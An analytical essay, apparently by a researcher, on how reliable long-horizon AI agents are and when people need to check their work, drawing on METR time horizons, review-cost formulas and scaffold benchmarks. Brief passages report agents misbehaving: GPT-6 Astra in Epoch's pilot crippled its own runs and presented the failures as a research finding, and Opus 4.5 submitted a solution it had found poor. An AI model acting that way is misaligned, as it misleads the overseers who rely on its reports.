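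Longer tasks are more likely to contain a part the agent can't do. If 10% of two-hour segments are beyond the agent, a two-hour task has a 10% chance of needing a person's help, an eight-hour project has a 34% chance, and a sixteen-hour project has a 57% chance. More attempts by the same agent don't reduce these chances, but a better agent would.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) suggests that this problem is common. It examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to its first fault. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, bad information had spread to places that restoring one agent's state would not reach.

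The faults began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. If the hazard were constant, the median first error in failed runs of the eight-hour project would come at 34%. That favours an early first check over evenly spaced ones, though an agent stuck in a loop keeps adding steps, which makes its original error look earlier than it was. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In principle, someone reading the record partway through could often have noticed the problem.

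The study gives less support to human review in particular. Claude, the AI annotator that made all these judgements, judged that human review would have reached 33% of the failures, while an independent judge, which could be another AI system, would have reached 74% by reading the neglected evidence. But nobody measured whether human annotators would agree with Claude or reran the agents with the proposed controls. The sample also may not represent single agents well. In just over half of the 29 runs from one of the systems, a content filter stopped the run, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

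A larger study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about early faults. It covers 1,794 hand-annotated runs from seven models doing command-line tasks. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

Some actions can't be undone at all. If the time-zone project sends corrected notices to customers in its sixth hour, a check at the end comes too late. Assuming a constant hazard and no earlier check, there is a 65% chance that the work contains an error by the time the notices go out. The developer therefore needs to review the work at an approval gate before they are sent, wherever the formula would place her next check.

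Rolling back can make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes earlier research in which restored agents repeated actions that had already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software can label each request so that the receiver ignores duplicates, but an agent may word its request differently the second time, so the label no longer matches. The study's own runs can't be used to measure how much harm this does, because in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system.

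### Experiments with people stepping in

Zhou and colleagues tested mid-task checks with 48 people who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. A scheduling model set the timing of the checks based on the agent's error rate and the time people needed to check and repair its work. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with these checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Four fifths of the participants preferred the mid-task checks.

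The benefit depended on where the error was. Checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This fits the model, since an early error spoils more of the later work. However, the researchers planted an error in every run they compared. At the accuracy they assumed for the agents, about a third of runs would have had no error. A mid-task check only adds time to those runs, so the average benefit in ordinary use would be smaller.

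The best evidence for much longer tasks comes from *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 20 programming tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. In one condition, a person gave the agent a plan without code. In another, the agent could ask for help up to three times, and a person explained what to do next but did not write code.

| Help for the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
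|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Test results, then another try | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Human plan at the start | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| Human guidance during the task | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Human plan and guidance | 61.7% | 50.0% |

With an average of 2.4 interventions, Claude Opus 4.6 passed about three and a half times as often as it did alone. This is strong evidence against leaving an agent of that ability alone on a task of that length. It doesn't show that help is worth more on long tasks than on short ones, because the experiment had no short tasks. The researchers also excluded tasks an agent could already do, which left more room for help to improve the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released much stronger models since.

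The timing of the help mattered less than the checkpoint model suggests. A plan at the start helped Claude Opus 4.6 as much as guidance along the way, and runs with the plan took 15 minutes instead of 40. When the model was given test results but no human help, it scored within a few points of both. An autonomous design can use tests, so much of the value of checking may not depend on a person. However, these were the benchmark's own tests, and a developer seldom has a complete set of tests for software that doesn't exist yet.

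Interaction can also do harm. *RealCLI* (2026) compared interactive runs with runs in which the agent had complete instructions from the start. Among matched trials, 17.9% passed only with interaction and 18.5% passed only without it, so overall pass rates differed by just 0.6 percentage points. Some of these differences are due to chance, because agents often get different results on the same task. Interaction may add little when the instructions already contain what a person would say later.

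Automated monitors show a similar pattern. In *Cadence* (2026), a language model read a coding agent's recent work at fixed intervals and gave the agent advice. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed alone, it succeeded 24% of the time with advice every three steps and 14% with advice every fifteen. On 145 tasks that it had solved alone, frequent advice made it do worse. A developer doesn't know beforehand whether the agent would succeed alone, so the interval that works best on average may be wrong for most runs.

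A check also works only if the error is already visible. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), an AI verifier that checked every five steps did slightly better on a set of desktop tasks than one that checked only at the end (24.3% against 23.4%). *Last Step Matters* (2026) found the opposite when the agent's own uncertainty triggered the intervention, which predicted failure poorly during a run. Letting the agent finish and restarting it if its confidence was low gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, on all three benchmarks and with both models. A person who knows what the booking calendar should look like may see an error halfway through that the agent's confidence doesn't reveal, but neither experiment tested this.

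## The gap between succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

When an unattended run ends, the developer can read the result closely, glance at it or use it unchecked. The right choice depends on how often such results are wrong. Premise 5, that agents are reliable enough on long tasks for unattended work to be usable, therefore needs a success rate that people can act on. METR's headline figure, the 50% horizon, doesn't provide one, because an agent fails half the time at that task length and the figure doesn't show which results are wrong.

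Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the time-horizon method, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. He wrote that when mistakes are serious and hard to detect, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### Tasks that someone has to check

Suppose the developer is willing to leave routine work unchecked if the agent gets it right 80% of the time. She can then hand over any routine task shorter than the agent's 80% horizon without reviewing the result. Beyond the 50% horizon, she should expect the agent to fail more often than it succeeds. The review band is the range of task lengths between the two horizons, where the agent often succeeds but someone must check its work.

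According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 reliably solved four of the 19 METR tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and solved another ten only some of the time. A firm that had given it all 19 would have had to check each result to learn which were usable.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval for the 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 |
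| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 42 minutes | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | about 70 minutes | 10.3 |

All the figures come from METR, but from different versions of its tasks and fitting method. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in AI systems, quotes the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the original suite. The interval beside it comes from the revised suite, which put the 50% horizon at one hour. Kwa gave the 42-minute figure from memory in an online discussion and thought it was for Opus 4.5. The 70-minute figure follows from a corrected value and the size of the correction, both of which METR published. The strongest models released since have 50% horizons too long for this suite to measure reliably.

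If the figures are taken at face value, the range of task lengths where a model's work needs checking has widened as well as moved upward. It was 20 to 55 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and is 70 minutes to 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

### From 80% to 99%

An 80% success rate is low for work that nobody will look at, so it would be useful to know the 99% horizon too. METR's curve gives one. In the formula given earlier for the horizon at any success rate *p*, the fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%. Writing *t*50, *t*80 and *t*99 for the three horizons,

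*t*80/*t*50 = 4^(−1/*b*)

*t*99/*t*50 = 99^(−1/*b*)

With 70 minutes and 12 hours, the first equation gives a slope *b* of about 0.595. The second then gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, roughly 1/2,300 of 12 hours. The 98% horizon, Kwa's threshold for some kinds of work, is about one minute.

The 19-second figure is too unreliable to plan around. The same calculation gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far weaker model, a 99% horizon of about two minutes. The result is so unstable because *t*99/*t*50 equals *t*80/*t*50 raised to the power ln 99/ln 4, or about 3.3, as dividing one equation's logarithm by the other's shows. If the 80% horizon doubles while the 50% horizon stays the same, the 99% horizon gets ten times longer.

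An error of that size in the 80% figure is quite possible. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Together these imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes, twelve times the earlier figure, although the results on longer tasks were unchanged. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten the whole curve.

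Estimates of the 99% horizon also depend on the choice of curve. A Weibull curve through the same 50% and 80% points puts the 99% horizon at seven seconds. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted separately to the data. Ord reports a Weibull 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve predicts, which here would be about one second. Both curves fit the observed results about equally well. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain and that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

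Kwa estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. METR's revised suite has 228 tasks in total. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero. Barry also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If agents have such a ceiling, even very short tasks need a check when they require 99.9% reliability.

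### Disputes over the 80% figure

The 80% horizon is estimated from more data, but statisticians' estimates of it differ by a factor of ten or more. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

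This makes "80% success" ambiguous. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks, easy and hard. The marginal horizon is shorter because harder tasks lower the success rate more than easier ones raise it. If an agent solves an average half-hour task 80% of the time, its success rate can be at most 20 points higher on an easier one but up to 80 points lower on a harder one. The two horizons are the same at 50% success, but at 80% Moss found that they differ by a factor of about ten, with a marginal horizon of roughly six minutes for the best models of December 2025.

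A developer needs the marginal horizon because she seldom knows, before handing over a job, whether it is unusually hard for its length. Kwa and Barry both accepted this in their replies, but neither accepted the six-minute figure. Kwa said METR's curve already comes close to the marginal definition because it uses every run on every task of a given length. For what was apparently Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of five minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A similar model that Barry had built gave marginal 80% horizons for recent systems that were about twice as long as METR's.

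Barry attributes the gap to METR's use of estimates for many task lengths. If a task listed at one hour takes a person five, agents will fail it more often than its listed length predicts, and Moss's model counts this as extra difficulty for AI. Barry used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Six minutes is therefore probably too short, though Moss is surely right that a single number doesn't show how widely tasks vary in difficulty.

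In a March note, Barry tests other choices of curve and tasks. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, so most of them narrow the review band. Excluding the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

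Barry compared several curves and found that one with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope implies a band from about 1 hour 36 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, a ratio of about five. A shared slope gives every model the same ratio by construction, and since it predicts better, much of the apparent widening from 2.8 to 10.3 may be noise.

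These disputes all concern METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon may be far shorter in real research. When Naam matched benchmark estimates to the models that OpenAI and Google had reported on, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

### Succeeding four times out of four

Researchers also measure reliability by running an agent on the same task several times. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives formulas for the chance that at least one run succeeds and the chance that all of them do. If an agent passes three of six runs, the estimated chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is 80%, and the chance that both succeed is 20%. A developer with a dependable test can use the 80% figure, because she can run the agent twice and keep a version that works. Without such a test, she can't tell which version works. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond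 pass@1*, found that success on a single attempt and consistent success diverge as tasks get longer.

Merlet Echavarría (October 2026), whose results Zhao reports, estimated the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Averaged over models, it was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter on the revised one. Merlet Echavarría interprets this as a gap in reliability, which it is, but the gap is smaller than chance alone would produce. If every task of a given length were equally hard, each run would need an 84% success rate for all four to have a 50% chance of succeeding, and Opus 4.6's curve reaches 84% at about 44 minutes. The average ratio of 2.39 instead puts its four-run horizon at about five hours.

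At five hours, the same curve gives a single run a 63% chance of success. Once one run has succeeded, the chance that three more would also succeed is 50/63, or about 80%, because success depends largely on which task the agent gets. The developer can therefore learn a good deal about how an agent will handle her nightly report by checking its first few attempts before letting it work unattended. She can't do this for the time-zone project, which happens only once.

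### When review pays

Let *q* be the chance that the result is wrong, *d* the chance that a review would catch the error, *L* the extra cost of an error that slips through compared with one caught at review, and *r* the cost of the review. Review pays when

*q* × *L* × *d* > *r*

This example uses the chance of error from the Opus 4.6 curve, with its 12-hour and 70-minute horizons. It assumes that the developer catches 80% of errors, that a review takes two minutes plus a tenth of the time a human would need for the task, and that a missed error loses the developer three times the time a human would need for the task.

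| Task length | Chance of error | Expected loss avoided | Review time | Missed error cost at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7% | 1.7 minutes | 3 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 70 minutes | 20% | 34 minutes | 9 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 8 hours | 44% | 8.4 hours | 50 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |

On these assumptions, she should skip the review for the ten-minute email fix and review the other two tasks. The last column is more useful because it doesn't depend on the guess about how much time an error would lose her. Reviewing the ten-minute task is worthwhile if a missed error would lose her more than 51 minutes, and the threshold for the 70-minute task is almost the same. Over that range, the consequences of a mistake matter more than the length of the task. If a wrong time in the confirmation email makes customers miss appointments, even the short fix is worth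 reviewing. Someone trying out a throwaway prototype might reasonably skip all three reviews.

On the 70-minute task, a reviewer also has to catch at least 21% of errors for the nine-minute review to be worthwhile. Anthropic's testers, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, would fall short if they were no better at catching errors in finished work.

A long unattended run can be useful even with a high failure rate. If the developer caught every failed eight-hour project and redid the work herself, she would spend 50 minutes on review and an average of 211 minutes redoing failures, for a total of 261 minutes instead of 480. In general, a run she will review is worth starting if its chance of success exceeds the review time divided by the time the work would take her, here about 10%. So at a 56% success rate, premise 5 holds when checking is much quicker than doing the work, but not when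 checking takes nearly as long, whatever the task's length.

This saving is relative to doing the job by hand. It could be smaller relative to a gated run of the same agent, because the approver may already have noticed some of the errors along the way. Review also takes more time per usable project than a single inspection, because failed projects have to be reviewed too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts and review, by the number of successes. If each review takes 50 minutes and 56% of projects succeed, review takes about 89 minutes per usable project.

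### If both horizons double

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% horizon. If a new model doubled both of Opus 4.6's horizons, its review band would run from 2 hours 20 minutes to 24 hours, and the ratio would still be 10.3. Tasks that take between 70 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes would drop out of the band, and the developer could stop checking them if an 80% success rate were good enough for her. Tasks that take between 12 and 24 hours would enter it. Under the review times assumed above, checking a task at the top of the band would take 146 minutes instead of 74.

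Whether she gains depends on the length of the projects she hands over. If she sticks to eight-hour projects, their failure rate falls from 44% to 34%. If she moves on to projects twice as long, the failure rate stays at 44% and each review takes about twice as long, so checking takes up roughly the same share of the work as before. Kwa also expects repairs to get harder, because an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take more labour.

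The doubling rate also shows how long a task stays in the band between succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably. Moving from 50% success to 80% requires the horizon to grow 10.3 times, or about 3.4 doublings, which takes a little over 14 months at 131 days each. Moving from 50% to 99% would take 11 doublings, or about four years, if the 99% horizon is 19 seconds, which is doubtful. With the shared slope, which gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, it would take a little under three years. These forecasts assume that the trend continues and that the curve keeps its shape, but they suggest that agents will often be able to do tasks of a given length long before people can stop checking the work.

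### Results that people grade

A program scores every run used to calculate these horizons, but the people who use the work may be stricter. METR's FAQ on time horizons notes that agents perform substantially worse when METR scores their work holistically instead of by algorithm. Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge into a shared project. In the time-zone project, a test can confirm that a reminder goes out at the right hour, but it won't usually reveal that the agent copied the conversion rule into nine files, where the next developer to change the rule could miss one. If reviewers would merge only half of the code that passes, an 80% success rate on the benchmark becomes 40% in use, and a task that looked safe to leave unchecked falls below the bottom of the band.

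Checking work by eye matters even more when there is no test for it. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Inconsistency also affects tasks far shorter than any time horizon. In a note for METR, Barry observes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. If an agent gets each small job right 98% of the time, and its failures are unrelated, it has only an 82% chance of getting ten in a row right. A developer who runs hundreds of these jobs unattended would notice an error rate of even a few per cent.

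Agents could shrink the review band by reporting which results are doubtful, since the developer could then check only those. The evidence on this is mixed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On some benchmarks but not others, the models have also become better at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from the ones they won't. The tracker also shows that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks.

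The research group Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models being tested, which a reviewer who read only the conclusions could easily have believed.

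In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The 65% from the first round is a share of the marks in a marking scheme, so it can't be read as a success rate or placed on METR's curve.

Epoch's results also leave out at least one success. Before publishing the first round, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate was probably good enough because a person can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right.

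## Whether agentic designs gain more on longer tasks

The hypothesis compares an agent with other ways of using the same model. An agent that completes only 56% of eight-hour projects could still be far better than any of them. Premise 2 requires a single call to do nearly as well as an agent on the ten-minute email fix, and the agent's lead to widen as tasks approach the length of the time-zone project. The agent's falling success rate on longer tasks can't show that its lead widens, because the single call's success rate falls too.

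A proper test would run the same model with and without an agent loop, on the same tasks, at several lengths. Researchers could then fit

ln(S/(1 − S)) = α + δA − βln *t* + γA ln *t*

where S is the chance of success, *t* is the human time in hours, and A is 1 with the loop and 0 without it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the number of successes per failure. The loop's advantage on a one-hour task is δ, and γ is the interaction, meaning how much that advantage changes with length. The hypothesis predicts a positive γ. If γ is zero, the loop multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

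Gated designs fit this test less well. If the developer accepts every request, the gated agent delivers the same work, but later. If she corrects the agent, her own knowledge affects the result.

### A uniform improvement can look uneven

Suppose that without a scaffold, the model has a one-hour horizon and a slope *b* of 1 on METR's curve. The table compares two scaffolds that both raise the horizon to two hours. One keeps the slope at 1, so it doubles the odds at every length. The other flattens the slope to 0.7, which gives the positive interaction that the hypothesis predicts.

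| Task length | No scaffold | Same slope | Gain | Flatter slope | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 95% | 4 points | 89% | −2 points |
| 85 minutes | 41% | 59% | 17 points | 56% | 15 points |
| 20 hours | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 17% | 12 points |

The first scaffold helps equally at every task length, but its gain in percentage points peaks at 85 minutes and is close to zero for the shortest and longest tasks. A study of tasks between six and 85 minutes long would find that the gain quadruples with length, while a study of tasks between 85 minutes and 20 hours long would find that it shrinks by three quarters. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would be evidence of an interaction between the scaffold and task length.

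Ratios don't solve the problem, because a scaffold's benefit can seem to grow or shrink with task length depending on which ratio is used. The same scaffold multiplies the success rate by 1.05 at six minutes and 1.9 at 20 hours, but it removes 48% of failures at six minutes and under 5% at 20 hours.

Someone who values the finished work may care about the extra human work completed per attempt, which is the gain multiplied by the length of the task. This is 16 seconds on the six-minute task, 15 minutes on the 85-minute task and 52 minutes on the 20-hour task. It never exceeds one hour, the difference between the two horizons. A developer with a single task to delegate therefore gets more from the scaffold if the task is long, even though the scaffold doubles the odds of success at any length.

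Percentage points are especially misleading on benchmarks with many easy tasks. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 METR tasks that take a person less than four minutes, so a scaffold could add at most two points on them. Almost any useful scaffold would then seem to help mostly on longer tasks.

Comparing odds avoids this problem only if METR's curve has the right shape. If the hazard is constant instead, doubling a one-hour horizon multiplies the odds by about 2 on a six-minute task and by 17 on an eight-hour one. The regression would show a strong interaction even though the scaffold had halved the hazard throughout. A safer test is to compare horizons at several success rates. The first scaffold in the table doubles the 80%, 50% and 20% horizons. The second multiplies them by 1.1, 2 and 3.6, so its advantage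 does grow with task length.

### Fixed pipelines on short repairs

SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real faults in open-source software, provides an early comparison between agents and fixed pipelines. Human annotators estimated that most of the repairs would take under an hour. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects published scores for the same model in different scaffolds. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-agent, where the model chooses its own steps, and 38.8% in Agentless, a fixed pipeline that finds the relevant code, writes candidate repairs and selects one.

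The pipeline had about 2.1 times the agent's odds of success. This result supports premise 2 for the models of 2024 and goes beyond it, since the less autonomous design did better. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot, which also follows a preset sequence of stages. Agentless and the agent OpenHands scored between those two.

Agents then improved greatly with better models. SWE-agent with added tools rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The survey's scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, but all three scaffolds are agents, so these scores don't show whether a fixed pipeline would have improved as much.

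Overall scores can't show whether the gain from an agentic design depends on task length. Agentless might have won easily on ten-minute repairs and lost on the few that take several hours. Splitting the scores by annotated repair time would show whether it did, though few of the repairs are long enough to be good evidence about an eight-hour project.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that longer tasks must favour the agent. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) models a scaffold that prescribes the first few stages of a task and leaves the rest to an autonomous agent. Each prescribed stage leaves the agent less to do but can fail, so adding one is worthwhile when it is more reliable than the agent would have been on the same part of the task.

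Suppose each stage covers an hour of human work, and the agent has a constant hazard and a four-hour horizon, so it completes each stage 84% of the time.

| Design | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 84% | 25% |
| Prescribed stages, 90% reliable | 90% | 43% |
| Prescribed stages, 80% reliable | 80% | 17% |

The same design is better at both lengths, but its advantage is larger on the longer task. If the agent's hazard rises during a run, it can be best to prescribe some stages and leave the rest to the agent. With a shape of 2 and the same horizon, the agent alone succeeds on 6% of eight-hour tasks. The success rate rises to 46% if the first seven hours are prescribed, with 90% reliability for each hour, and the agent handles only the last. These figures assume that someone can write suitable stages in advance, which is probably harder for the time-zone project than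 for a typical repair.

### Comparing one agent loop with another

Most recent experiments compare different scaffolds around an agent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents achieve longer horizons than METR's own scaffolds. ReAct, the simplest of METR's scaffolds, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Before every action, Triframe has an adviser suggest a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Codex is another simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start subagents to search or plan, and, like Codex, it prompts the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

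Neither commercial product clearly did better. In random redraws of the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe only 14.5% of the time. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain this, because raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon.

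The commercial scaffolds sometimes hindered the models. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although the test had no user. METR points out that people usually run these products interactively, so this kind of test may not suit the products.

All four scaffolds are autonomous designs, so the comparison doesn't measure what a single call would achieve. It also compares only 50% horizons, which can be equal even when the slopes differ. If two scaffolds both had a five-hour horizon but had slopes of 1 and 0.6, they would succeed on 95% and 86% of 15-minute tasks, respectively, and on 20% and 30% of 20-hour tasks. The comparison would miss the second scaffold's substantial advantage on long tasks.

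Averages can hide an interaction in the same way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in several coding scaffolds. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If one scaffold scored ten points higher than another on long tasks and ten points lower on short ones, their averages could still be nearly equal. The scaffold did affect token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

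In the same study, runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and run length held constant. Testing may be one source of the loop's advantage, because a single call can't run a test and respond to the result. But agents may also be more likely to run a final test when the work is going well, so testing may not have caused the whole difference.

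The loop itself could still be valuable even though the differences between scaffolds are small. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises steeply when a model first gets a few basic tools, then levels off as the scaffold becomes more elaborate. It presents this as an intuition rather than a measured law. If it is right, studies that compare one full agent with another measure the flat part of the curve, while the hypothesis about autonomy depends on the steep part.

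### Scaffolds built for long runs

*Harness Engineering* also observes that long interactive sessions benefit from memory management that short benchmark runs don't need. A scaffold can save a record of progress, summarise old messages or start a fresh agent when the history gets too long. These features help little on a five-step task, so they are a plausible reason for agentic designs to gain more on longer tasks.

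*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) added a scaffold to Claude Code in which a manager tracks the task's state, an executor works within a limited history, and an auditor checks the result. With the model held fixed at Qwen 3.7-Plus, success rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. On 34 longer computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 35.3% in the new scaffold, about three times the earlier rate.

Part of a jump like that can come from how researchers count success. Suppose a workflow has ten independent parts and a scaffold raises the reliability of each from 80% to 90%. The share of parts done correctly rises by ten points, but the chance of completing the whole workflow roughly triples, from 11% to 35%. With only two parts, that chance rises from 64% to 81%. The larger relative gain matters to a user who needs the whole job done, but a scaffold can produce it without handling long runs especially well.

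Very long runs bring practical problems too. In the 12-hour tasks of *EdgeBench* (2026), an agent can go idle and stop early. The standard scaffold keeps one session going and restarts it after a crash. A second arrangement has the agent set a goal and pursue it until the result passes validation. A third repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files, with a progress file to read and update. The second and third often did better than the standard scaffold, though not for every task and model. Starting a new agent could help if hazard rises because the history gets cluttered. But the third arrangement also writes a judge's feedback into the progress file, so the fresh start may not account for all of its gain.

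One robotics experiment did separate short tasks from long ones. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) let an agent based on GPT-6 Astra control a robot directly, then let it hand some of the work to a separate model trained on robot movements. Handing off work raised success on long-horizon tasks by about 13 percentage points, to just over 40%. On short tasks, the agent outperformed the trained models both on its own and when it handed off work.

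The benefit came from a second model's skill rather than from giving the first model more autonomy, although the pattern looks like the one the hypothesis predicts. One of the trained models scored 42.0% on the long tasks by itself, slightly more than the combination's 40.4%. Tabletop tasks also gained 11 to 14 points, so the kind of task mattered too.

### The same problems with more time

METR's 2024 RE-Bench experiment kept the tasks fixed and varied the time allowed, comparing human experts with AI agents on seven machine learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

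Those agents were most competitive with people when time was short, because people made better use of the extra hours. Agents' time horizons have grown more than tenfold since then, so the crossover near eight hours is almost certainly out of date.

Even a new version of the experiment would only partly test the hypothesis, because it would compare agents with people rather than with other designs built on the same model. Giving an agent more time on a fixed problem also differs from giving it a longer problem. An agent that gets stuck after two hours may gain nothing from six more, yet succeed on an eight-hour project whose parts are all within its ability.

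### What the ARC-AGI-3 gap says about length

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November 2026. It did so in a setup adapted to the model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one.

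The two setups differ in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In both, the model plays without human approval, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure the value of autonomy.

It does suggest why the number of steps could matter. In a one-move game the two setups would be almost identical, because the model would have nothing to remember. OpenAI had examined the cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning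 and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth.

Dropping old messages can do harm only in games long enough to reach the limit. Losing the reasoning does harm from the second move onward, and might do as much harm in a short game as in a long one. In one game that OpenAI chose to show, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Scores for every game by level or move number would show whether the gap usually widens during play.

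The overall scores don't give a consistent effect size either. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the gap between the setups was 36 points at the highest reasoning effort and 80 points at low effort. The model scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup at every effort level, so the gap depends almost entirely on its score without the extra memory. The score also rewards using few moves relative to human players, so a result of 70.3% doesn't mean that the model failed 30% of the games.

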